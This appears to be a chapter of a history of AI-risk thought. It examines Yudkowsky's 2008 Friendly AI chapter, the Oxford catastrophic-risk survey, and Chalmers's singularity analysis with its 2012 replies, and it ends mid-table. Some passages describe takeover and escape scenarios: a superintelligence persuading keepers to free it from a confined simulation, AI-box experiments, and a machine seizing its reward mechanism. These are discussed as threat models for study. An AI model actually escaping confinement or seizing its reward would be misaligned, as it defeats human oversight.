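Yudkowsky's chapter was titled "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". In the August 2006 draft, he wrote that as far as he could tell there were "no existing major works to cite" (Yudkowsky, 2006). He acknowledged in a footnote that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the standard AI textbook, mentioned Good's intelligence explosion and called for research.

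Yudkowsky began with the habit of picturing machines as people. Complex adaptations have to be nearly universal within a sexually reproducing species. If one of them needs ten genes, and each gene is present in half the population, only one individual in 1,024 has all ten, which is too few for natural selection to favor the combination strongly. Humans therefore share the same basic emotions and can predict one another by imagining themselves in the same situation. A machine need not share any of these adaptations. Yudkowsky's comic example was the magazine cover on which a monstrous alien carries off a woman in a torn dress, as if a giant insect would find her attractive. He also cited an experiment in which people heard stories about a computer with sensors covering the whole Earth and still tended to picture it in human terms.

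Yudkowsky called it the "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy" to conclude that an AI will do something because it could. A superintelligence could presumably bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but it will do so only if it wants giant cheesecakes. He found the same mistake in pessimists' claims that AI will destroy humanity and optimists' claims that it will cure diseases, when the only reason given was that it could.

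He then tried to define intelligence without reference to human qualities, using the idea of an "optimization process", a system that "hits small targets in large search spaces to produce coherent real-world effects". He gave the example of a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict a single turn, but he can predict where they will end up. Similarly, people might be unable to foresee a superintelligent machine's actions and still be sure it would reach its goal, so the choice of goal would matter enormously.

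Yudkowsky thought people underrate the power of intelligence because the word makes them think of professors. He argued that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between an amoeba and a human. He also argued that an intelligent machine could be dangerous even without guns, since humans used their intelligence to invent guns.

#### The nuclear pile

Yudkowsky relied on Good's argument for the claim that machine intelligence might rise very fast. In his version, the machine rewrites its own code instead of designing a successor, and people cannot rewrite their own brains in this way.

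He compared such a machine with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in a Chicago squash court in 1942. The physicists added graphite and uranium layer by layer. The outcome depended on a number, k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. When k is below 1 the reaction dies away, and when it is above 1 the reaction grows. Yudkowsky carried the idea over to self-improvement:

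- If each improvement triggers 0.9994 further improvements on average, one improvement leads to about 1/(1 − 0.9994), or roughly 1,700, in all. Then progress stops.
- If each triggers 1.0006, there is no limit. After 10,000 rounds, a single original improvement is producing about 400 new ones per round.

A very small change in k separates the two cases, and slow, steady work may produce that change. The reactor took years to build, but the reaction inside it ran at the speed of neutrons. The comparison is a good answer to people who dismiss an intelligence explosion because AI research has been slow.

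The comparison with Fermi's reactor does not fill the gap in Good's argument. Fermi could calculate in advance that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers, but nobody could calculate k for a program that rewrites itself, or show that k would stay above 1 as improvements got harder to find.

Yudkowsky's other main analogy was human evolution. Natural selection acted on human ancestors fairly steadily for millions of years, and then people went from caves to skyscrapers in a few tens of thousands of years. But he also wrote that human brains are much the same as they were ten thousand years ago. If so, most of that progress came from accumulated knowledge, so it is weak evidence about what happens when a mind improves its own design.

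Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely, but he presented this as his current opinion, not as something he had proved. He gave two further reasons for assuming large jumps: it is the cautious assumption for a designer, and it discourages people from building AI they do not understand. Both are sensible grounds for choosing a safety standard, but neither makes a jump more probable. Hanson, who also contributed to the volume, disagreed and expected gains to spread across many firms and machines. The Singularity Institute, under its new name, later published their exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013).

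Yudkowsky's most speculative pages concern what a fast machine could do to the physical world. A mind running a million times faster than a human brain would do a year of thinking every 31 seconds. He imagined it working out how proteins fold, using proteins to build simple molecular machinery, and gaining large-scale control of matter within about a week. He said this was only one path he could imagine. The scenario requires that molecular nanotechnology be feasible, which was disputed, and that the machine need few slow experiments.

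His practical conclusion requires a weaker assumption than this. If the first machine past some threshold could decide what happens to all the later ones, its makers would have to get its goals right at the first attempt. A review on the blog Bayesian Investor, *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), called the claims about speed implausible but noted that the argument requires only an important first-mover advantage, which depends weakly on how fast AI improves. This is right up to a point, but the advantage shrinks if improvement is slow enough for rivals to catch up.

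#### Two ways to fail

Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean both a machine built to have specified, beneficial motives and the knowledge needed to build one. He thought people trying to build such a machine could fail philosophically or technically.

A philosophical failure occurs when developers build the wrong thing, so that nobody benefits even if it works as designed. Yudkowsky's example is a well-meaning programmer who instructs an AI to establish communism or another favourite political system. The early communists mistakenly expected communism to make people's lives happier. An AI instructed to improve lives could learn from such a mistake, but one instructed to establish the system would continue regardless.

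A technical failure occurs when code does not do what its programmers think it does. Yudkowsky told a story, which he admitted might be apocryphal, about army researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. It did well on all their photographs but no better than chance on the army's. The network had learned to recognise the weather, because the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones.

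He used this to criticise a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, which was to train machines to recognise happiness in people's faces and voices, then use the result as the values of more intelligent machines. While such a machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so its makers would have seen nothing wrong in their tests. Once it was powerful enough, it might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces, if its training had never taught it to tell them from real smiles.

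Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, protested that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework in which a machine learns to get more reward, with one particular kind of neural network. He also thought it absurd that a generally brilliant machine could be so stupid about faces. The first complaint is fair as a matter of terminology. Yudkowsky's chapter contains an answer to the second: the machine might understand exactly what its makers meant and still have no motive to act on it, because its motives come from the code they wrote.

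This part of the argument is by far the best supported. It requires only that a system meet situations its makers did not test and have enough power for the difference to matter, without an intelligence explosion or nanotechnology. Yudkowsky relied on his expectation of a sudden jump in intelligence for the separate questions of how likely the failure is and whether people could correct it in time.

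#### Why safety had to come first

He concluded that researchers must learn to build Friendly AI before anyone builds a machine of human-level generality, because they might get little warning. They could not rely on a switch or a reward button, which a smarter machine might seize, and they could not add good motives to a finished design. Faster computers made the timing worse, he argued, because they let people build AI with less understanding but did not help make it Friendly.

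People also needed time to train. Yudkowsky cited research suggesting that outstanding work in any field takes at least ten years of effort, and he thought the relevant knowledge was spread across decision theory, probability, evolutionary biology and several other subjects.

Yudkowsky did not want a lot of money for the field. He predicted that if the Gates Foundation offered $100 million for Friendly AI, a thousand scientists would rewrite their grant proposals to look relevant, and most of what they produced would be false solutions. He preferred multi-year grants for young researchers who had become interested without being paid. An outsider who wanted only academic respectability would hardly have argued this way, though the view also suited his small institute, which already worked on the problem.

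His judgement of particular techniques has a mixed record. He compared the early hope that a neural network trained by backpropagation would be intelligent to alchemy, but engineers have since built the most capable AI systems with networks trained this way. He was much closer to right in fearing that the field would perfect powerful methods whose workings nobody could see, and would then struggle to make them safe.

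In his other chapter, Yudkowsky surveys psychological research on errors that distort judgements of large risks, including overconfidence, judging a danger by how easily examples come to mind, and caring little more about a million deaths than about a thousand. He argues that talk of extinction seems to put people in a different frame of mind, so that someone who would never hurt a child may say that perhaps humanity does not deserve to survive.

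### The Oxford conference and its survey

Two weeks after the book came out, the Institute held a conference on the same subject in Oxford, from 17 to 20 July 2008. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported the results of an informal questionnaire that asked participants for their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median answers were as follows.

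| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
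| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | not asked | not asked | 19% |

Superintelligent AI ties for first place among the causes of extinction. Unusually, the median respondent thought extinction by AI as likely as a billion deaths from it, but thought extinction by nuclear war only a tenth as likely as a billion deaths from nuclear war. Participants seem to have pictured an AI disaster as all or nothing. The editors had similarly written in the book that with Yudkowsky's kind of superintelligence, people might be either completely safe or altogether doomed.

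Sandberg and Bostrom did not state how many people they asked or how many answered, so the response rate is unknown. They plotted the individual answers as dots and told readers to treat the results with caution. They left out blank answers, although some respondents may have left a blank to mean zero. If so, the published medians are too high, perhaps especially for the more exotic risks, which sceptics would be most likely to skip.

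The choice of respondents matters more, because people who travel to a four-day conference on global catastrophes tend to think such catastrophes are worth worrying about. The hosts had also been writing about superintelligence for a decade. An expert on pandemics who attended would have had no special knowledge of AI. The 5 per cent figure comes from guesses that an unknown number of interested people made in July 2008, not from a survey of AI researchers, which others conducted later.

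Respondents also disagreed about what to do. Some advised policymakers not to fund AI and nanotechnology, while others wanted crash programmes to put both technologies in the right hands. Years later, a commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, listed the conference poll as one of three earlier anonymous surveys and noted that all three had produced lower estimates than the survey in the post.

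### Reviews, and the problem of the invited chapter

The press reviews that the publisher quotes on the Portobello Bookshop's page *Global Catastrophic Risks* were friendly. *Nature*'s reviewer called the book "a mine of peer-reviewed information", and the *Natural Hazards Observer*'s reviewer described it as "risk assessment meets science fiction". Publishers choose quotations to sell books, so these show little about how either reviewer judged the AI chapter.

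Seth Baum, then at Pennsylvania State University, reviewed *Global Catastrophic Risks* in *Risk Analysis*, a leading journal in its field (Baum 2009). He thought global catastrophic risk was "emerging as its own field of study". He summarized the AI chapter in one sentence, saying that AI was very hard to assess but might eventually destroy humanity or, if Friendly, protect it from every other catastrophe. He was particularly glad that the editors had included "exotic" risks such as AI and nanotechnology, which lacked strong institutional support. He also found some chapters clearly more authoritative than others, but did not name them.

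Craig Lerner, a law professor at George Mason University (Treder 2009, *American Spectator reviews Catastrophic Risks*), was less sympathetic. In *Risky Business*, published in The American Spectator, he called the essays learned and generally balanced, but he placed the book in a long line of failed prophecies of doom and suspected that such warnings end in demands for more government. He repeated the AI chapter's joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months, but did not discuss Yudkowsky's argument about goals.

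Peter McCluskey, who blogs at Bayesian Investor, took the chapter most seriously and called it probably the most important in the book. Yudkowsky had thanked him for comments on the draft. Reviewers from outside Yudkowsky's circle thus accepted AI as a proper item on the list, or at least did not object to it, and did not examine the reasoning.

Yudkowsky's invitation to write the chapter is very weak evidence that specialists accepted the argument, because it came from a sympathetic editor. Bostrom, who helped choose the book's subjects and authors, had argued with Yudkowsky on the Extropians' list and had written for the same blog. An astronomer wrote the asteroid chapter and a virologist wrote the one on pandemics, but nobody with a university post in AI wrote for the book. Oxford University Press could have approved the volume on the strength of the other chapters. Yudkowsky did not claim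 that specialists had accepted the argument, and he wrote in the draft that AI researchers still did not see Friendly AI as part of their problem.

However, the physicist Cosma Shalizi, who had no stake in the Institute, read a complete draft closely and critically. Wilczek, Posner and Rees let their names appear on a contents page that included superintelligence, and they would presumably have objected to anything they thought disreputable. But appearing in the book did not mean agreeing with all of it. Lerner noticed that the chapter on climate change attributed recent warming to greenhouse gases, while Arnon Dar, in the chapter on cosmic hazards, tentatively attributed it to the sun.

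The volume seems to have made superintelligence an acceptable subject among people who study large risks, but not to have changed its standing among AI researchers. It also gave later writers Yudkowsky's work to cite, after he had complained of having nothing to cite himself. University libraries bought the book, and the press reissued it in paperback in 2011.

The two men's next joint appearance with a university press is better evidence. They wrote a chapter on the ethics of AI for a Cambridge University Press handbook of artificial intelligence (2014). This chapter was also invited, but the handbook's editors, the philosophers Keith Frankish and William Ramsey, were not part of the Institute, and the book was a reference work about AI itself.

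Bostrom and Yudkowsky opened "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" with a problem that any reader could recognise. A bank uses a machine-learning program to assess mortgage applications, a rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination, and nobody can find out how the program reached its decision. They argued that programs which take over social functions should meet the standards people expect of officials, such as responsibility, transparency and predictability. They then discussed machines that act in situations their designers did not foresee, and whether a machine could have moral status. They held that a mind's moral status should not depend on whether it runs on neurons or silicon, if its functions and experiences are the same. They discussed superintelligence and Good's intelligence explosion last.

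## David Chalmers's analysis of the singularity, 2010

Until 2010, most of the academics who took an intelligence explosion seriously in print were Bostrom and people he knew. That year David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher of mind who directed the Centre for Consciousness at the Australian National University, published a 59-page article arguing that philosophers and scientists should take the singularity seriously. Philosophers already knew him for what he called the "hard problem" of consciousness, which is to explain why brain activity comes with any inner experience.

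### From a conference talk to a journal article

Chalmers had long believed that an intelligence explosion was possible. As a graduate student in the early 1990s, he worked in Douglas Hofstadter's AI laboratory at Indiana University. He wrote in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that he had felt at the time as if he had thought up the idea himself. He suspected that he had got it from others, since he knew Moravec's *Mind Children*. In 1997 he came across the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website.

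Chalmers developed the idea only when he was invited to the Singularity Institute's fourth annual Singularity Summit, held in New York on 3 and 4 October 2009. More than 800 people attended, and a weekend ticket cost $498, according to Myers (2009), in *Machine Intelligence*. KurzweilAI's advance notice, *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009* (2009), billed him alongside Kurzweil, the inventor whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* had popularized the word "singularity". Michael Vassar, the Singularity Institute's president, said in the notice that he wanted the meeting to cover "deeper philosophical issues of consciousness".

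Wood (2009), who was in the audience, called Chalmers the star speaker of the first day in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation*. Judging by his account, the talk already had the labels and much of the argument of the later article. Khan's *Singularity Summit 2009* reports that Chalmers admitted to being an outsider. Over the following months, Chalmers gave versions of the talk at the West Point military academy and at universities in New York, Delhi and Australia. He also spoke in Oxford on 10 May 2010, at an event co-hosted by the Future of Humanity Institute (Oxford Martin School, *Lecture*, 2010). That spring he put a draft online and asked for comments. In the announcement, which the blog post *David Chalmers* (2010) reproduces, he called himself "still an amateur on these topics". The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published the final version, *The Singularity: A Philosophical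 Analysis* (Chalmers 2010).

Chalmers's authorship mattered because he had built his reputation on other subjects and could have damaged it by writing about this one. Philosophers who would never have opened a Singularity Institute paper would at least look at one of his. His support is weaker evidence that the argument could persuade sceptics, because he had been sympathetic since his student days. The journal's readers were mainly interested in consciousness, so AI researchers were less likely to see the article.

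Some philosophers had to be told why the subject deserved their time. In *The Singularity and Simulation*, a blog post about the talk, Brown found its general line very persuasive. The first commenter asked why anyone should take "this singularity business" seriously. He suspected its supporters of inferring that computers are becoming more intelligent because they are becoming more powerful, and then that they will soon be conscious. Chalmers made neither inference in the article. He did not count a gain in speed as a gain in intelligence, and his argument for superintelligence did not require machines to be conscious.

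### Why academics had ignored the subject

Chalmers wrote that philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers had not found the singularity very interesting, though one might expect them to. Good's paper had made little impression, even though he was an eminent academic. Later discussion had taken place on internet forums, in popular books and media, and at the Singularity Institute's workshops. Chalmers named a few exceptions, including Bostrom, Hanson, Moravec and Hofstadter. Hofstadter had organised symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000.

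He thought the resistance was a shame and suggested that the idea's "highly speculative flavor" had perhaps caused it. That can't be the whole explanation, because philosophers of mind readily discuss zombies (creatures physically identical to people but without consciousness) and machines that teleport people by copying them. Chalmers himself had built much of his career on arguments about zombies. It seems more likely that philosophers disliked speculative forecasts, particularly those from enthusiasts outside the universities.

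Chalmers argued that even a small chance of a singularity justified some thought, because the benefits could include an end to disease and poverty, and the dangers included the end of the human race. He also pointed out that the practical questions depended on old philosophical ones. For example, predicting whether a superintelligent machine would behave well required some view of how intelligence and values are related.

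### The argument from AI to AI++

Chalmers used "singularity" to mean Good's intelligence explosion, not the stricter sense of a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. He distinguished this from a "speed explosion", in which machines of human intelligence design faster processors, run on them, and so design the next processors sooner. If speed doubles after every two years of the designers' own working time, the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, and the third six months, so infinitely many would fit into four years. Physical limits would stop this long before then. Either explosion could happen alone, but each would strengthen the other.

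He then defined three levels of machine intelligence:

- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human;
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human;
- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

With these labels, his argument runs as follows.

1. Before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI.
2. If there is AI, then soon afterwards, absent defeaters, there will be AI+.
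3. If there is AI+, then soon afterwards, absent defeaters, there will be AI++.
4. So before too long, absent defeaters, there will be AI++.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon afterwards" to mean within decades. "Before too long" is the sum of the three periods. He deliberately chose long periods, whereas Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, Yudkowsky had once predicted a singularity by 2021, an estimate he later disowned, and Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers thought the main bottleneck was software, so he distrusted forecasts based on hardware speed. He would have been surprised by human-level AI before about 2040, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. Brown remembered him suggesting 3,000 years in discussion, presumably as an outer limit.

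A "defeater" is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war and a decision not to build the machines. Chalmers did not count every possible cause of failure as a defeater, because that would have made the conclusion trivially true. A sceptic who thinks the machines are too hard to build therefore has to reject a premise. But the conclusion concerns what people and their machines will be able to do, so someone can accept it and still expect that they will never do it.

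### The case for human-level AI

Chalmers gave two arguments that there will be AI. One starts from brain emulation, as Sandberg and Bostrom had defined it two years earlier.

1. The human brain is a machine, that is, a complex system of parts that interact according to laws.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate this machine.
3. An emulation of it would be AI.

Several well-known philosophers and scientists had disputed some of these steps. J. R. Lucas, Roger Penrose and Hubert Dreyfus held, for different reasons, that human thought does not work like a computer program. Chalmers replied that the argument did not require AI to be an ordinary computer. If the brain relies on unusual quantum processes, as Penrose believed, engineers could in principle build a device that uses them too.

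John Searle and Ned Block had argued that a machine might behave exactly like a person and still lack a mind. Chalmers set this objection aside by defining intelligence in terms of behaviour alone. A system that produces superintelligent plans and inventions will transform the world whether or not it is conscious. This definition was probably his most useful contribution to the debate about AI's dangers, because it separated that debate from the much harder one about consciousness.

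Chalmers could not rule out the view that a nonphysical mind acts on the brain in ways no machine could copy. He had some sympathy with this view, since he held that consciousness is something over and above the physical facts. But he saw little evidence that consciousness affects behaviour in a way engineers could not reproduce.

The other argument is based on evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight. People have foresight, so they should be able to produce such intelligence much faster. Chalmers admitted that this argument fails if evolution needed an enormous amount of luck, or a history too complex for anyone to repeat. He also conceded that every approach to AI had proved surprisingly difficult and that decades of failed predictions ought to reduce confidence. But he thought the evidence distinctly favoured success within centuries.

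### Methods that can be extended

Chalmers argued that if researchers create AI by an "extendible" method, one that people can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems, they will soon improve the method and get AI+. Computer products generally go out of date quickly because the methods used to make them are extendible.

Some ways of producing intelligence are not extendible. Biological reproduction regularly produces human-level intelligence, but Chalmers observed that better sex does not produce cleverer babies. Direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution all seemed extendible to him, because engineers can keep improving a program, a learning algorithm or a selection process.

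Brain emulation, the method in Chalmers's main argument for AI, does not by itself lead to AI+, because a more exact copy of a brain is still only as clever as the original. Chalmers answered that emulations would help researchers find a method that does. They could run on faster hardware, work in large groups, or undergo experiments on their own design. He also thought that if AI was possible, some learning or evolutionary process could probably produce it. Both replies are reasonable, but they leave the second premise less secure than the comparison with ordinary computer products suggests.

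An opponent could also claim that humans already have the highest possible intelligence, or that there is no easy path from human intelligence to anything greater. Chalmers did not find this very plausible, because it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had recently reached the highest intelligence that physics allows.

### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers rebuilt Good's argument as a chain to support the last step, from AI+ to AI++. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, AI₀ its creator, and δ (delta) the difference in intelligence between them. AI₁ is a better designer than AI₀, so it can create AI₂, which exceeds AI₁ by at least δ. AI₂ can create AI₃ in the same way, and enough steps lead to AI++. Chalmers added that the steps would probably be quick, because the machines would run on hardware much faster than a brain.

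Every link in the chain depends on what Chalmers called the "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He called this the most crucial assumption in the argument, and in *A Reply* he wrote that the success of his arguments "may turn largely" on it and on related questions.

A calculation with hypothetical figures shows why. It sets human intelligence at 1 and assumes that AI++ requires 100, a multiple Chalmers used as an example. In every column, the first AI+ is 10 per cent more intelligent than its makers, and only the later gains differ.

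| Generations | 10% gain every time | Gain halves each time (10%, 5%, 2.5% …) | Gain is 10% divided by the generation number (10%, 5%, 3.3% …) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| 25 | 10.8 | 1.21 | 1.45 |
| 50 | 117 | 1.21 | 1.56 |

With a steady gain of 10 per cent, the machines pass 100 in the 49th generation. If the gain halves each time, Chalmers's own example of how the thesis might fail, they level off near 1.21, as in the earlier objection to Good's argument. In the last column there is no ceiling, but reaching 100 would take about 60 billion billion generations. Superintelligence therefore arrives in a useful time only if the gains do not shrink too quickly, even if each machine can build a better one and intelligence has no upper limit.

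Chalmers offered some reasons to think that gains in intelligence would not shrink as machines designed better machines. A small difference in ability between people can make a large difference to what they design. In his example, Alan Turing could design a computer while an average person could design nothing of importance. He also thought that machines would not have to improve in small steps, because a clever designer can recognize a promising kind of system that is quite different from existing ones and build it directly. And if gains in intelligence did shrink, a large gain in speed would still bring some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

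The comparison with Turing is weak support. It concerns two people who face the same problem, but each machine in the chain faces a harder problem than the one before because it has to improve on a better design. Turing's computer also wasn't a better designer of computers than Turing. The point about speed is stronger, but a machine that thinks at human level a thousand times faster is not superintelligent in Chalmers's own sense, because he had distinguished speed from intelligence.

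The meaning of "10 per cent more intelligent" is also unclear. Chalmers noted that if the argument works on one scale of intelligence, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. He therefore restricted the argument to scales that fit people's ordinary judgements of intelligence. He also noted that the thesis needs to hold only for one kind of machine that people can build, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

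### An explosion without a single measure of intelligence

Many researchers doubt that intelligence is a single thing, or that anyone could compare it between people and machines. Chalmers therefore restated the argument in terms of particular abilities. Let G be an ability such as programming, and let G′ be the highest level of G in any system that a given system can create. G is self-amplifying if people can create a system with more G than they have, and G′ then rises at least in proportion to G as each machine creates the next.

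If the first machine has δ times as much G as people do (δ is now a ratio), the nth machine has at least δⁿ times as much. A hundredfold increase takes log 100 / log δ generations. For δ = 1.1, that is about 48.3, which matches the table.

An explosion in programming ability alone might interest only programmers, so Chalmers added a second ability, H, that people care about, such as doing science, waging war or making peace. H will also explode if large enough increases in G, the ability that is already exploding, always bring some increase in H. He considered this more plausible for science than for happiness, though a weaker link to happiness was possible because an unhappy machine might be good at creating happy ones.

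With this version, Chalmers answers critics who object to the word "intelligence". It also raises the question of which other abilities would improve along with the one that improves itself, which Good's version had hidden. The argument still relies on the proportionality thesis, which is now part of the definition of a self-amplifying ability.

### What might prevent it

Chalmers divided the possible obstacles into three groups. There might be no self-amplifying ability, because of diminishing returns or some other limit. Such an ability might exist but bring no other important abilities with it. Or the abilities might all exist but nobody would use them, and the defeaters belong to this third group.

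Some defeaters depend on circumstances. A war, a nanotechnology accident, or a disaster caused by AI systems themselves could halt technical progress. The process might also run short of energy or money, as most feedback processes in nature eventually run short of some resource, but Chalmers expected energy to last for many generations of machines.

Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational. People might lose the desire to build AI as the prospect came closer, or governments might forbid it. AI+ machines might decline to create successors, either because they were designed not to or because they saw that a successor would not be in their interest. A single machine that strongly wanted to create better ones could overcome these obstacles if it came first, but other machines might be able to stop it if it came later.

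Chalmers asked cadets and staff at West Point whether the US government would try to prevent AI or AI+. They agreed that it would not, because trying would make a foreign power more likely to build it first. Chalmers thought an arms race might follow once governments understood what was at stake. The answer from West Point suggests that a general wish for caution would not be enough to act as a defeater, since each country might continue development even if it wanted to stop.

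### Constraints on the machines

Chalmers asked what designers could do in advance to make a good outcome from an intelligence explosion more likely, but did not try to settle whether the outcome would be good or bad. He distinguished internal constraints on a machine's abilities and values from external constraints on its contact with the human world.

Chalmers thought that building machines that answer questions and have no goals of their own would be a useful start, but he expected that somebody would eventually build autonomous machines, so he concentrated on the machines' values. Machines based on human brains would probably share basic human values, whose faults people at least understand. Programmers might write values directly into other machines. If a machine learned or evolved, they would have less control, because they could only reward or select the behaviour they wanted.

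In the article, Chalmers worried particularly about evolved machines, because selection favours systems that reproduce rather than systems that defer to another species. He advised developers to try human-based AI first, if they could. This was a change from his Summit talk, where, according to Wood, he had called simulated evolution both the most plausible route to AI++ and the safest.

Chalmers did not expect humans to survive in the long run if a machine valued scientific progress but was indifferent to human existence. He regarded Yudkowsky's plan for machines with provably benign values as an ideal that the first AI was unlikely to meet. As a more modest measure, he suggested giving the first machines a strong dislike of creating successors, so that people would have time to study each generation.

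Most of this advice assumes that an extremely intelligent machine could have almost any goal, a view that Bostrom later named the orthogonality thesis. Chalmers traced the assumption to David Hume, who held that reason does not determine what one values. Immanuel Kant held that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would be moral. If Kant was right and intelligence brings rationality with it, a superintelligent machine might replace the values its makers had chosen with better ones. Chalmers leaned towards Hume but was not certain. This may have been the most inviting part of the article for academic philosophers, because it connected a dispute they already taught to the question of human survival.

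The external constraint Chalmers discussed most was building AI inside a simulated world from which nothing could escape, which he called the "leakproof singularity". A strictly leakproof simulation would be pointless, because nobody could observe it without letting information out. A superintelligence that understood human psychology could also persuade its keepers to release it. To prevent this, they would have to keep information from getting in as well, by not talking to the machine or letting it read human texts. Chalmers concluded that nobody could confine a superintelligence that wanted to leave, but that the method might give people some control over the early stages. Developers have since done the opposite, training their most capable systems on human writing and connecting many of them to the internet.

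Confining the machines to a simulated world raises a moral problem if they are conscious. Chalmers wrote that switching off that world would then be a form of genocide, and he suggested slowing it down instead.

### Uploading, consciousness and personal identity

Roughly the last two-fifths of the article is about what would happen to people. Chalmers saw four possibilities: extinction, isolation from the machines, life as their inferiors, or integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves. He preferred integration, which in the long run would probably require "uploading", the transfer of a mind from a brain to a computer. A machine might destroy the brain while scanning it, scan it and leave it intact, or replace it neuron by neuron.

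Anyone considering uploading their mind would want to know whether the upload would be conscious. Chalmers adapted an argument from his 1996 book *The Conscious Mind*. He imagined tiny devices replacing a woman's neurons one at a time, each doing exactly what the old neuron did. Her behaviour never changes, and she goes on saying that she is conscious. If she has lost her consciousness by the end, it either vanished at one particular replacement or faded over many. If it vanished, a single neuron made all the difference. If it faded, there was a time when she had lost most of her experience, perhaps seeing only in black and white, but sincerely described a world full of colour. Chalmers found both possibilities very implausible and concluded that consciousness would probably remain throughout. He knew this was not a proof, since an implausible outcome may still be true and no instrument can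 detect consciousness.

A conscious upload might still be somebody else. Here Chalmers drew heavily on Parfit, and he set two arguments against each other.

- Suppose that a machine scans Dave's brain without harming it and creates a digital copy. Dave is still there in his body, so the copy, "DigiDave", seems to be a different person. Destroying the original brain would hardly turn DigiDave into Dave, so destructive uploading looks like death.
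- Now suppose that surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. No single month's replacement seems to end his life, so he apparently survives all of them. If he can survive the change over years, he can perhaps survive it over hours or seconds, so instant uploading looks like survival.

Chalmers presented one argument that a person would survive being uploaded to a computer and another that they would not, and the two conclusions cannot both be right. Philosophers were divided on a related question. In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive teleportation with new matter, and 31 per cent towards the view that the person would die. Chalmers was inclined to be optimistic about uploading, but he would have hesitated before an upload that destroyed his brain. He was reasonably confident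 that people could survive gradual uploading, especially if they stayed conscious throughout.

Chalmers also considered readers who would die before the technology arrived. A superintelligence might rebuild them from brain scans, recordings and writings, though it was even less clear whether that would count as survival. He planned to write about the singularity so that his successors might reconstruct him, "if only to prove me wrong".

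None of this makes superintelligence more likely, and a reader can reject all of it and still accept all three premises. But it linked the singularity to problems on which Chalmers was an acknowledged authority. Bostrom's institute had won acceptance in much the same way, through work that other philosophers could recognise as philosophy.

### What was new

Chalmers acknowledged in a footnote that others had discussed the main ideas many times, especially outside universities. He wrote that he wanted to analyse them, perhaps strengthen their foundations, and bring them to the attention of philosophers and scientists. He credited the idea of a speed explosion to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and to Yudkowsky. He referred readers to *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length web document from the Singularity Institute, for the values of machines, and said it covered most of the issues in much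 more depth. He also cited Yudkowsky's experiments in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to persuade another to let it out.

Chalmers contributed mostly to the structure of the argument. He separated the steps that Good had run together, identified the assumption on which it most depends, and showed how to state it without a general measure of intelligence. He also sorted the obstacles, so that an opponent had to say which premise was false or which obstacle would stop the process. Shanahan (2012), an AI researcher, credited him with introducing the term AI+. Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, called him the first to provide a detailed and comprehensive philosophical analysis of the singularity. Awret had reason to praise the article, since he was the guest editor of a special issue about it, but Bostrom's earlier papers had examined Good's reasoning in far less detail.

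The article also made the non-academic writing easier to cite. Its bibliography put Yudkowsky's web pages and the Future of Humanity Institute's technical report on brain emulation in a philosophy article, alongside works by Searle and Parfit. A Blackwell collection republished the section on uploading as *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers 2014), and the journal's publisher reprinted the whole article in a book, listed as *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2016).

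## The replies to Chalmers, 2012

In 2012 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* printed 26 commentaries on Chalmers's article, followed by his answers. A group of commentators had responded to Bostrom in *Futures* nine years earlier, but that journal's readers were futurists. Philosophers and AI researchers wrote most of the replies to Chalmers.

### The commentators

Chalmers gave a plenary talk on the singularity at the 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson, Arizona. At a closing party, he and Uziel Awret agreed that the talk would suit a special issue. Awret invited comments from philosophers, AI researchers, biologists, futurists and science-fiction writers, and others sent unsolicited papers. He received enough for two double issues.

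Twenty-eight people wrote the 26 pieces. Chalmers counted nine academic philosophers and eight AI researchers among them. The others included an economist, a physicist, a psychiatrist, a neuroscientist, the science-fiction novelist Damien Broderick, and Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute. Chalmers also sorted the articles by their attitude to a singularity.

| Attitude | Articles | Authors |
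|---|---|---|
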